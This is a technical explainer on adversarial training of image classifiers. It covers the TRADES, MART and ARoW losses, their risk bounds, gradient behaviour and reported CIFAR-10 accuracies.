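In the weighted sum above, w is the share of inputs under attack, so it never needs to exceed 1. The weight λ can be 6 because it also has to correct for a difference in scale, since cross-entropy and the KL divergence approximate their 0-1 errors with different degrees of slack. In practice, the user finds a value for λ by experiment.

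The penalty depends on both predictions, so training can lower it by moving the attacked prediction towards the clean one or by making the clean prediction less confident. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability on every image would have no penalty, and only the first term prevents this.

Some methods penalized unstable predictions before TRADES. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, used the Euclidean distance between the outputs on the clean and attacked inputs. In the documentation of the TRADES code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues insist that the penalty should be a calibrated loss. A distance can penalize a harmless perturbation more than one that changes the label. Moving a score from 10 to 6 changes it by 4 but keeps the label the same, while moving it from 0.5 to −0.5 changes it by only 1 and reverses the label.

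### The attack on the KL term

The attack in PGD-AT increases the cross-entropy, while the one in TRADES increases the KL divergence from the clean prediction. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Compute the clean prediction p(x) and hold it fixed.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a quarter of one of the 255 levels.
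3. Run 10 steps of PGD on KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

The noise moves the attack off the clean input, where the gradient is zero. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of class k on the attacked input is p_k(x′) − p_k(x), which is zero when x′ = x. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) approximates the divergence for a small perturbation r as ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of this approximation is Hr, which is tiny when r is tiny. But PGD uses only the sign of each component, so the first step already has its full length.

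*Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that, for a two-class logistic model and a small enough radius, the perturbation with the largest divergence points towards the decision boundary. For example, if the positive class has a probability of 0.70 and the attacker can shift the score by 1 either way, moving towards the boundary gives a divergence of 0.12, and moving away gives 0.09.

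The difference between the two is small, and gradient ascent may not find the better one. In this linear model, the divergence rises in both directions from the clean input, so PGD keeps moving in whichever direction the random noise first moved it, and about half of the starts would lead away from the boundary. This proportion may not hold for deep networks with ten classes, which have more complicated boundaries.

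When the network mislabels an image, the correct class may lie across the nearest decision boundary. The KL attack can then push the image towards that class, and the penalty trains the network to keep its wrong prediction. An attack on the cross-entropy pushes the image away from the true class whether or not the network labels the original correctly.

### A penalty that needs no labels

Neither the KL penalty nor its attack uses the true class. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, includes a version of the TRADES attack that runs without labels. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) had already penalised the KL divergence under the perturbation that changes the prediction most, and noted that finding this perturbation requires no label. It aimed to make the model smoother, and TRADES later added the link to the robust risk.

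Unlabelled images can therefore contribute to the second term of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues observe. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that several groups reached this conclusion independently at about the same time. One of the resulting methods, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to label the rest. A second network then trains on all the images with the TRADES loss. The first term uses these pseudo-labels, but they only need to be reasonably accurate, not perfect. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), 8,000 true labels plus more than 500,000 unlabelled images gave robust accuracy comparable to the best fully supervised method of the time.

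Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training, which uses extra data, removes the trade-off completely in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every labelled set size. The gains were largest with small labelled sets, where adversarial training had reduced accuracy the most. This supports their view that much of the loss in accuracy comes from having too little data.

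### The 2019 experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of λ to measure its effect. The attack radius was 0.031, and the test attack was PGD-20 with steps of 0.003. The last column of the table is the difference between the two accuracies, which estimates the boundary risk from below.

| λ | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
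| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

From the lowest weight λ to the highest, the measured boundary risk halves, while the natural risk doubles from 8.7% to 18.3%. As λ rises, each point of robust accuracy gained requires giving up more standard accuracy. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 gains 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of standard accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 gains 6.0 points and loses 5.3. For a user who expects an attack on half of all inputs, the best weight in the table is 3, and 2 is almost as good.

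On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

Changing λ doesn't necessarily let TRADES reach every good compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Picot and colleagues trained a logistic model on two Gaussian classes, for which they could compute the best possible combinations of the two accuracies. TRADES reached many of these combinations but missed one range of them, including the one with the highest average accuracy. Their own penalty, based on a different distance between predictions, reached them all. This was a single two-dimensional example, and on CIFAR-10 their penalty improved robust accuracy by only about one point.

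The main comparison used a larger network, WRN-34-10, which is a wide ResNet with 34 layers.

| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT, main comparison | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| PGD-AT, separate run by Zhang and colleagues | 85.49 | 47.66 |
| Cross-entropy on clean and attacked inputs | 85.25 | 45.89 |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

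At λ = 6, TRADES gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy over the first PGD-AT network and lost 2.4 points of standard accuracy. Its standard accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of the second PGD-AT network. The method in the third row also has separate terms for the clean and attacked inputs, but it compares the attacked prediction with the true label. It did no better than PGD-AT, which suggests that splitting the loss is not enough and that comparing the two predictions matters. However, given the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues, the table overstates the loss function's contribution.

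TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against almost 2,000 submissions. Other competitors supplied the attacks and could see only the predicted labels. On average, they needed perturbations 11.4% larger to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up. The robustness is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the attack Zhang and colleagues chose, although the contest measured the size of the smallest successful perturbation rather than accuracy at a fixed radius.

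The 2019 accuracy figures were measured with a weak attack. At λ = 6, accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps, which seemed to confirm the result. But Zhang and colleagues released the trained network and invited others to attack it, and the results table in their code repository shows 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.92% under the strongest attack listed, from December 2020. Accuracy also varies between retrained TRADES networks. Picot and colleagues report averages of 50.5% and 52.1% under AutoAttack for two training set-ups at the same λ.

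## MART: press harder on misclassified examples

MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training) uses the KL penalty from TRADES but weights it separately for each image. The weight is large for images that the network mislabels even when they are clean, and very small for images that it labels correctly with high confidence. The rest of the loss, like PGD-AT's, compares the prediction on the attacked image with the true class.

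Strictly speaking, an adversarial example is an altered input that the network mislabels even though it labels the original correctly. An image that the network already mislabels therefore has no adversarial examples, yet PGD-AT and TRADES attack it like any other. This led Wang and colleagues, in developing MART, to ask whether attacking such images contributes as much to robustness as attacking the rest.

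### The subset experiment

The experiment in the MART paper used an eight-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. The attack took 10 steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified subset, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed the comparison subset.

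Wang and colleagues then retrained the same network several times, each time changing only how training treated one subset of the images, and measured robust accuracy on the test images under PGD-20.

| Change to one subset | Effect when the subset is misclassified | Effect when the subset is correctly classified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, clean images only | Large drop in robustness | Slight drop |
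| One gradient step instead of 10 PGD steps | Almost no change | Some drop |
| KL penalty added to the cross-entropy | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

Earlier work had found that removing a small share of the training data does not reduce robustness. The top row suggests that this holds for correctly classified images but not for misclassified ones. The middle row shows that misclassified images need some perturbation, though not a strong one. This makes sense because the model already gets these images wrong without an attack. The bottom row shows that the loss on misclassified images matters more than the attack used on them, which led to MART.

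The two subsets were the same size but probably didn't influence the weights equally. Cross-entropy already gives hard examples more influence, so any change to how misclassified images are treated should have a larger effect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of misclassification from that of difficulty. A third subset of images that the network only just labels correctly would have helped, because similar results for that subset would suggest that difficulty was the cause.

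### The misclassification-aware risk

To turn the finding into a loss, Wang and colleagues write a separate 0-1 risk for each group of images. Let x′ be an input in B(x, ε) that maximises the 0-1 error.

For an image that the network labels correctly when clean, MART uses the ordinary robust error, 1{F(x′) ≠ y}. A term for unstable predictions would count the same error twice, because when F(x) = y, the prediction changes under attack exactly when it becomes wrong.

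For a misclassified image, they add the stability term:

1{F(x′) ≠ y} + 1{F(x) ≠ F(x′)}

The MART paper argues that lowering the robust error directly may be too hard for an image that the network mislabels even without an attack, but that training can at least make the prediction stable.

Multiplying the stability term by 1{F(x) ≠ y} switches it off for correctly classified images, so a single formula covers both groups:

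R_misc(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i [ 1{F(x_i′) ≠ y_i} + 1{F(x_i) ≠ F(x_i′)} · 1{F(x_i) ≠ y_i} ]

Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 35 of those. The 15 images it already misclassified also count as robust errors, so there are 50 errors and the robust risk on these images is 0.50. If the attack moves 4 of the 15 to a different wrong class, R_misc counts those 4 twice, which makes it 0.54.

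The added term counts a misclassified image only when the attack replaces one wrong label with another, for example when the network labels a cat as a dog before the attack and as a deer after it. With two classes this can't happen. The attack maximises the error, so the network also mislabels the attacked image, and there is only one wrong label it can give. The term is then always zero, and R_misc equals the robust risk.

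With more than two classes, the value of the stability term can depend on which solution the attack returns. A misclassified clean image already has the maximum error of 1, so it is a valid choice of x′. That choice makes the term 0, while another valid choice may make it 1. The formula therefore gives only weak grounds for a large penalty on misclassified images, and the subset experiment is a better argument for it.

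### Replacing the three indicators

R_misc contains three 0-1 indicators, and MART replaces each with a differentiable function.

**Error on the attacked image.** In place of 1{F(x′) ≠ y}, MART uses boosted cross-entropy:

BCE(p(x′), y) = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) )

The left-hand part is the cross-entropy that PGD-AT minimises. The right-hand part, the margin term, grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. For the attacked cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.10 for deer, the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the margin term is 0.69, for a total of 1.61. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the model would correctly predict cat. The margin term would fall to 0.36, but the cross-entropy would still be 0.92.

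The table gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit for the attacked cat photograph, showing which logits MART pushes harder. A negative value means that gradient descent raises the logit.

| Part of the loss | Cat | Dog | Deer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Margin term | −0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

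The margin term doubles the pressure on dog, the strongest rival, and in this example cancels the pressure on deer. With two classes, the margin term would equal the cross-entropy, so boosting would only double the loss.

Boosted cross-entropy divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) is still an upper bound on the 0-1 error, since the loss is at least 2 ln 2 whenever the prediction is wrong. This bound is never looser than the one from ordinary cross-entropy, because the margin term can't exceed the cross-entropy.

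Wang and colleagues justify the boost by arguing that attacked images make the decision boundary more complicated and so require a stronger classifier. They call it a simple boost that worked well in their experiments and say other boosted losses could work too. The derivation of R_misc does not require this particular margin term.

MART replaces the indicator for a change of prediction, 1{F(x) ≠ F(x′)}, with KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), as TRADES does. This divergence is positive whenever the predicted label changes, but also when only the confidence changes. The KL penalty therefore also applies to misclassified images that keep the same wrong label under attack, which R_misc does not penalize.

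MART replaces the clean-image error indicator 1{F(x) ≠ y} with 1 − p_y(x), the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. This weight is close to 1 for a confident mistake and close to 0 for a confident correct prediction.

The loss for one image is then

BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The clean cat photograph has a true-class probability of 0.70, so its weight is 0.30. With a divergence of 0.21 and λ = 6, the penalty is 0.38 and the total loss is about 2.0. The penalty is roughly a fifth of the total, compared with more than three quarters of the TRADES loss for the same pair of predictions. With a true-class probability of only 0.20 and the same divergence, the weight would be 0.80 and the penalty 1.00.

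The weight measures lack of confidence in the true class, which usually but not always accompanies a misclassification. If the true class is cat, clean probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.25 for a third class give the correct label, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give the wrong label, dog. The weight is 0.55 in both cases. A later method, CoW, uses the opposite weighting.

MART's inner maximisation runs PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy for every image, as PGD-AT does. This avoids the weakness of the KL attack on misclassified images. But the resulting x′ does not maximise the penalty, so MART may measure less instability than an attacker could cause.

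Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), from 2018, had already made a hard split between correctly classified and misclassified images. It uses the cross-entropy on an attacked version of each correctly classified image, with an attack radius chosen for that image, and on the clean version of each misclassified image. In the subset experiment, leaving misclassified images unattacked harmed robustness more than any other change.

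### The push towards the right label on clean images

MART has no separate loss for clean accuracy. Boosted cross-entropy uses the true class, but only on the attacked image. The KL divergence uses the clean prediction but not the true class. Only the weight, 1 − p_y(x), depends on both the clean image and its label.

Write D for the divergence KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)). If gradients flow through the weight, the product rule gives

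∇[ (1 − p_y(x)) · D ] = (1 − p_y(x)) · ∇D − D · ∇p_y(x)

A gradient descent step moves against this gradient, so the last part raises the probability of the true class on the clean image. Since the gradient of −log p_y is −∇p_y / p_y, the same part can also be written as

−D · ∇p_y(x) = D · p_y(x) · ∇CE(p(x), y)

MART therefore contains a hidden clean cross-entropy term with the coefficient λ · D · p_y(x). For the cat photograph, this coefficient is 6 · 0.21 · 0.70, or about 0.88, so the term has almost as much weight as in TRADES, where the coefficient is always 1.

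MART's direct pressure towards a correct clean label can be much weaker for a misclassified image. Suppose the probabilities of cat, dog and deer are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 on the clean photograph and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 after the attack. The divergence is 0.07 and the coefficient is about 0.09. The pressure weakens when the prediction is stable or the true class has little probability, and a confident mistake often has both properties. It is therefore weakest on some of the images that MART is meant to emphasise.

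All of this assumes that the weight is treated as a function of the network's parameters, not as a constant. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that gradients should flow through it. They reject a hard decision because training could not directly optimise the condition, and they name joint learning of the soft decision as an advantage over MMA. An implementation that held the weight constant would still emphasise the same images but would lose the hidden cross-entropy term.

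The KL divergence has the opposite effect on the clean prediction, because it pulls the clean probabilities towards the attacked ones and so lowers the probability of cat. The table compares the two effects for the cat photograph at λ = 6, using the same attacked prediction throughout. The values are derivatives with respect to the clean cat logit, so a positive value means gradient descent lowers that logit.

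| Source of the derivative | TRADES | MART, gradient through the weight | MART, weight held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Clean cross-entropy, explicit or hidden | −0.30 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Total | 1.17 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

In this example, both methods lower the network's confidence on the clean photograph, but MART lowers it much less. The hidden term cancels about 60% of the KL divergence's effect. These figures cover only the direct effect on one logit. The clean and attacked images pass through the same weights, so boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image will usually raise the probability of cat on the clean one too.

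### Objections to the penalty on misclassified images

If the network labels a clean image of a cat as a dog, a stable prediction will be consistently wrong. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) calls the alignment between misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful.

For the misclassified cat, the penalty helps on the attacked photograph, where it raises the probability of cat from 0.10 towards the clean value of 0.20, but hurts on the clean photograph, where it lowers the probability from 0.20 towards 0.10. Boosted cross-entropy also pushes towards the correct label on the attacked photograph, where its value is 4.2, against 0.35 for the weighted penalty at λ = 6. So MART does not simply train the network to keep its mistake. The objection is stronger against TRADES because of its KL attack.

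*A3T* (2022) criticizes the attacked images that MART trains on. It argues that the network misclassifies an image because training examples of another class lie very close to it and prevent the network from fitting it. By this reasoning, MART adds new samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted class around the misclassified image. *A3T* instead perturbs misclassified images to lower their loss, which reduces their effect on the decision boundary.

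This is hard to reconcile with the large drop in robustness that Wang and colleagues saw when they left misclassified images unattacked. Their experiment doesn't rule out the alternative, though, because it removed the perturbation instead of using one that lowers the loss. It does count against the simpler idea that training on clean versions of misclassified images is enough.

### Ablations and unlabelled data

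Robustness fell when Wang and colleagues retrained the model without parts of the loss, or with ordinary cross-entropy in place of boosted cross-entropy. These results support using the full combination, including the margin term, which the derivation doesn't require. But the ablations measured robustness with PGD, which maximizes the same cross-entropy as the training attack. A part that helps against PGD may help less against an attack that uses a different loss.

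MART also has a semi-supervised version, in which Wang and colleagues use unlabelled images to improve robustness further. Unlabelled images are harder to use in MART than in TRADES, whose penalty needs no labels. MART's boosted cross-entropy and weight both depend on the true class, so an unlabelled image needs an estimated label before it can contribute to either. Wang and colleagues released several networks, including a wide ResNet, WRN-28-10, trained with 500,000 unlabelled images.

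### The original scores

The main comparison used WRN-34-10, the architecture from the TRADES experiments, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The scores below are from each method's best checkpoint, so robust overfitting late in training doesn't distort them.

| Method | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | CW accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 52.68 | 50.73 |
| TRADES | 56.40 | 51.98 |
| MART | 58.56 | 54.58 |

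The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, maximizes the largest wrong logit minus the true one, so it doesn't stall when the softmax probabilities approach 0 or 1.

MART led TRADES by 2.2 points under PGD-20 and by 2.6 under CW. Its lead over PGD-AT fell from 5.9 points under PGD-20 to 3.9 under CW, so some of that lead was specific to attacks on the cross-entropy.

MART's 5.9-point lead is measured against a PGD-AT baseline of 52.68%. That baseline is fairer than the 47% in the TRADES comparison, but it is still below the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues reached with early stopping, which would reduce the lead to 0.9 points. The two PGD-AT results come from different training set-ups, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that tuning could account for most of MART's lead.

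MART does not remove robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues found that it reduced but did not prevent the late rise in cross-entropy on attacked test images, and that the error rate did not improve significantly.

### Checks for gradient masking

A high score under PGD could also come from gradient masking. Wang and colleagues checked for this with black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered images on another network and tries them on the target.

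They also used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). This attack compares the loss when a random pattern is added to the image with the loss when the same pattern is subtracted. It averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient using only the network's outputs, so it can still find a useful direction when backpropagation returns zeros. Wang and colleagues concluded from their checks that gradient masking did not explain MART's robustness.

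MART later lost its lead under the stronger AutoAttack. *Adversarial training method with adaptive attack strength* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists 51.1% for MART, 51.7% for PGD-AT and 53.4% for TRADES. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) traces the weakness of MART and similar methods to small gaps between the true class's logit and those of other classes, although MART's margin term was meant to widen the decision margin.

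## ARoW: press harder on examples the attack defeats

ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization) uses the KL penalty from TRADES and, like MART, gives each image its own weight. MART bases the weight on the clean prediction, but ARoW bases it on the attacked one, so the weight is largest where the attack leaves the true class little probability. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and the attack cuts this to 0.05. MART multiplies the penalty by 0.05, which is one minus the clean probability, while ARoW multiplies it by 0.95, which is one minus the attacked probability.

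Yang, Kong and Kim introduced the method in *Adaptive Regularization for Adversarial Training* (2022), with a bound for two classes. Their 2023 version extended the bound to any number of classes and simplified the loss. They regard most earlier adaptive weights as heuristic and present ARoW as the one that follows from an upper bound on the robust risk.

### The bound and its proof

For each image x, let z be an input in B(x, ε) that changes the predicted label, if any input there does:

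z ∈ argmax over x′ in B(x, ε) of 1{F(x′) ≠ F(x)}

The choice of z doesn't depend on the true class. The bound is

R_rob(θ) ≤ R_nat(θ) + E [ 1{F(x) ≠ F(z)} · 1{F(z) ≠ y} ]

The proof starts from the TRADES identity, R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy. The natural risk appears on both sides, so it is enough to prove a lemma about the boundary risk:

R_bdy(θ) ≤ E [ 1{F(x) ≠ F(z)} · 1{F(z) ≠ y} ]

If an image contributes to the boundary risk, its clean label is correct, so F(x) = y, and some allowed perturbation changes that label. Since z changes the label whenever possible, F(z) ≠ F(x). The label at z therefore also differs from y, so both indicators equal 1. Every image that contributes to the left side thus also contributes to the right side, which proves the lemma.

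The right side can exceed the robust risk only because of images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Such an image adds to the gap when the model gives z a different wrong label. With two classes, the only other label is the correct one, so the bound equals the robust risk.

The table shows how much each kind of image contributes. The last column is a TRADES-style bound, R_nat + P(F(x) ≠ F(z)), which has no condition on the label at z.

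| Clean label | Label at z | Robust risk | ARoW bound | TRADES-style bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | same wrong label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| wrong | another wrong label | 1 | 2 | 2 |

ARoW's bound is tighter than the TRADES-style bound in one case, when the network mislabels the clean image and the perturbation corrects the prediction. The TRADES-style bound counts that image twice, first because it is mislabeled and again because the perturbation changes the prediction.

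In the earlier example of 100 images, the network mislabels 15 when they are clean and another 35 under attack. Suppose that z changes the predicted label of 4 of the 15 to a different wrong label and of 8 to the right one, and leaves 3 unchanged. The robust risk is then 0.50, ARoW's bound is 0.54 and the TRADES-style bound is 0.62. The risk MART starts from is also 0.54 if its attack moves the same 4 images to a different wrong label.

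*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) compares the bounds for two classes when a surrogate loss replaces the 0-1 errors. Its bound multiplies the TRADES penalty by the probability, given the image, that the label at z is wrong. This probability is at most 1, so the bound is never larger than the TRADES one.

The bound leaves open whether the weight should come from the attacked prediction or the clean one. An image counts toward the boundary risk only if the model classifies its clean version correctly, so one could test F(x) = y instead of F(z) ≠ y. The extra term then equals the boundary risk for any number of classes, not just two. Yang and colleagues use this test to derive CoW (Confidence Weighted Regularization), whose weight grows with the probability of the true class on the clean image. A similar argument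 supports both weights, so the case for preferring ARoW has to come from experiments.

### From the bound to the loss

To obtain a loss, Yang and colleagues replace z and the indicators one at a time.

1. PGD supplies an attacked input x′ in place of z. It usually maximises the KL divergence, as in TRADES.
2. Cross-entropy with label smoothing replaces the clean error, 1{F(x) ≠ y}.
3. The KL penalty, λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), replaces the change of label, 1{F(x) ≠ F(z)}.
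4. The weight 2(1 − p_y(x′)) replaces the error at z, 1{F(z) ≠ y}.

The factor of 2 comes from the last replacement. If the label at x′ is wrong, the true class has probability at most 1/2, so the weight 2(1 − p_y(x′)) is at least 1. If the label is right, the weight is at least 0, so in both cases it is an upper bound on the indicator. Without the factor, a wrong label with a true-class probability of 0.40 would get a weight of only 0.60, and the bound would fail.

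The loss for one image is

CE_α(p(x), y) + 2λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x′))

For the cat photograph, the divergence is 0.21 and the attacked probabilities are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. At λ = 3 the full multiplier is 6, so the penalty is 6 · 0.21 · 0.60, or 0.75. The TRADES penalty with a multiplier of 6 would be 1.25.

At equal λ, ARoW's penalty is larger than TRADES's exactly when the true class has probability below 1/2 on the attacked image. It can be almost twice as large when the attack succeeds completely, and it approaches zero when the attacked prediction is correct and confident. The penalty used in training can therefore be larger than TRADES's even though the bound behind it is tighter.

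The bound is tighter because perturbations that correct the model's prediction on a misclassified image add nothing to its second term. The loss still penalises these perturbations unless the model gives the true class a probability of 1 on the attacked image. If that probability is 0.60, the weight 2(1 − p_y(x′)) is 0.80, only slightly below the constant weight of 1 in TRADES.

In the 2022 loss, λ alone multiplied the penalty, and the weight was max(0, 1 − p_y(x′) − τ). Yang and colleagues included the cut-off τ to treat attacked images with true-class probabilities of 0.9 and 1 as equally robust. With their usual τ of 0.2, attacked images with a true-class probability of 0.8 or above had no penalty. The 2023 loss omits τ.

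### Label smoothing and calibrated probabilities

Ordinary cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. A softmax output never quite reaches these values, so training can always lower the loss on a correctly classified image by making the logits larger, which encourages overconfidence. Label smoothing removes this incentive by spreading a share α of the target evenly over all classes. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the smoothed loss CE_α is lowest when the true class has probability 0.82, and higher confidence raises it.

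Yang and colleagues use smoothing to get calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of predictions made with a probability of 0.80 should be correct. (This is unrelated to the classification-calibrated losses in the TRADES theory.) Calibration matters more for ARoW's weight, which depends on the actual values of the probabilities, than for the predicted label, which depends only on their order.

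Suppose the attacked probabilities are 0.60 for the true class and 0.30 and 0.10 for two others. Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves every predicted label unchanged but raises the true-class probability to 0.97, so the factor 1 − p_y(x′) falls from 0.40 to 0.03. If the network is overconfident, this factor would give the image almost no weight, even though the attack has brought it fairly close to the decision boundary.

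This reasoning has a gap, because ARoW smooths the target for the prediction on the clean image but takes its weight from the prediction on the attacked image. A network can be well calibrated on clean images and still be overconfident on attacked ones. Smoothing may help with both, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### How the label enters the attacked term

The TRADES penalty doesn't use the label. ARoW's weight does, and the effect depends on how an implementation computes the gradient.

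If gradients flow through the weight, the product rule produces a hidden cross-entropy term, as it does in MART, but here on the attacked image. With D again standing for KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

∇[ D · (1 − p_y(x′)) ] = (1 − p_y(x′)) · ∇D + D · p_y(x′) · ∇CE(p(x′), y)

The last part is the gradient of the PGD-AT loss, multiplied by D · p_y(x′). The full coefficient in ARoW is 2λ · D · p_y(x′), which is 0.50 for the cat photograph at λ = 3. On this image, ARoW's gradient therefore includes about half the PGD-AT gradient in addition to the gradient of its clean cross-entropy.

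If the code holds the weight constant, the hidden term disappears. ARoW would then differ from TRADES only in its label smoothing and in how strongly it penalises each image.

The next table shows the effect of the hidden term in two cases. In the first, the attack defeats a correct prediction, as above. In the second, the network mislabels the clean cat image as a dog, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The attack changes these to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives the right label. The values in the table are derivatives of the penalty with respect to the cat logit on the attacked image, with a multiplier of 6 for both methods. A negative value means gradient descent raises the logit.

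| Source of the derivative | Attack defeats a correct prediction | Attack corrects a wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES penalty | −1.80 | 1.80 |
| ARoW, KL part | −1.08 | 0.72 |
| ARoW, hidden cross-entropy | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| ARoW, total | −1.38 | 0.42 |

In the second case, the TRADES penalty pulls the attacked prediction away from the right label and back towards the wrong clean prediction. ARoW does the same, but less than a quarter as strongly. More than half of the reduction comes from the weight, and that part remains even if gradients don't flow through the weight.

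The reduced weight also weakens a useful correction. When only the attacked prediction is correct, the KL divergence helps by pulling the clean prediction towards it. The derivative for the clean cat logit is −1.62 under the TRADES penalty and −0.65 under ARoW's.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-Off* (2025) identifies a "gradient conflict" between penalties on unstable predictions and the classification objective. The KL part and the hidden cross-entropy have the same sign in the first case but opposite signs in the second, so the second case is a simple example of this conflict.

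As in MART, the hidden term is weak when the model is confidently wrong. The mislabelled cat in the MART example has a true-class probability of 0.10 under attack, so the factor 1 − p_y(x′) is 0.90, but the coefficient is only 0.04. ARoW strongly encourages a stable prediction on this image but adds almost no direct pressure towards the correct label under attack.

Using the clean image's label for the attacked image may also introduce label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that a perturbation can distort the true label distribution while the training label stays the same, and they connect this mismatch to robust overfitting. ARoW's weight and hidden cross-entropy both depend on the clean image's label, unlike the TRADES penalty.

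### Unlabelled images and the released code

Like MART, ARoW needs an estimated label before it can use an unlabelled image. In their follow-up on training with few labels, Yang and colleagues use a second network, the teacher, which they train by semi-supervised learning. If q_c(x) is the teacher's probability for class c on the clean image, the new weight is

1 − Σ_c q_c(x) · p_c(x′)

If the teacher gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the weight is 0.62, close to the 0.60 from the true label. The method also trains the network to match the teacher's predictions on clean images. With labels for only 8% of CIFAR-10, it achieved standard and robust accuracy comparable to supervised adversarial training with all the labels. The result supports using an estimated label in the weight, though matching the teacher's predictions probably accounts for part of the accuracy.

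In the README for the 2023 paper's code, Yang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty setting of 7 and a smoothing share of 0.2. The paper's loss multiplies the penalty by 2λ, so λ is 3.5 if 7 is the whole multiplier, or 7 if the code applies the factor of 2 separately. It is unclear from the README which is true, or whether gradients flow through the weight. Anyone reproducing ARoW should check both, because a mistake about the factor would double or halve the penalty.

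For CIFAR-100, the attack in the README also uses cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence, to make training more stable. A cross-entropy attack should seldom make the model classify a previously misclassified image correctly, so the case in which ARoW's bound improves on TRADES becomes rare in training.

### Varying the penalty weight

As in TRADES, a larger λ increases robustness but lowers standard accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 version of ARoW reached 85.30% standard accuracy and 49.66% accuracy under AutoAttack at λ = 2.5. Doubling λ to 5 raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points, to 51.33%, and lowered standard accuracy by 2.8 points, to 82.53%.

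One setting in the 2022 experiments, a multiplier of 6 with no cut-off, is equivalent to λ = 3. With a smoothing share of 0.4, it gave 84.65% and 50.11%, which fall between the two results above. However, the 2022 paper also lists exactly 85.30% and 49.66% for a different setting, a multiplier of 6 with τ = 0.2, so the row for λ = 2.5 may not come from a separate run.

Yang and colleagues also varied the multiplier on the larger WRN-34-10, using the 2022 loss with τ = 0.2. They trained with stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from many points late in training to limit robust overfitting.

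| Multiplier | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 89.49 | 56.96 | 54.00 |
| 6 | 88.59 | 58.18 | 54.82 |
| 8 | 87.59 | 58.61 | 55.21 |
| 10 | 86.51 | 58.90 | 55.41 |

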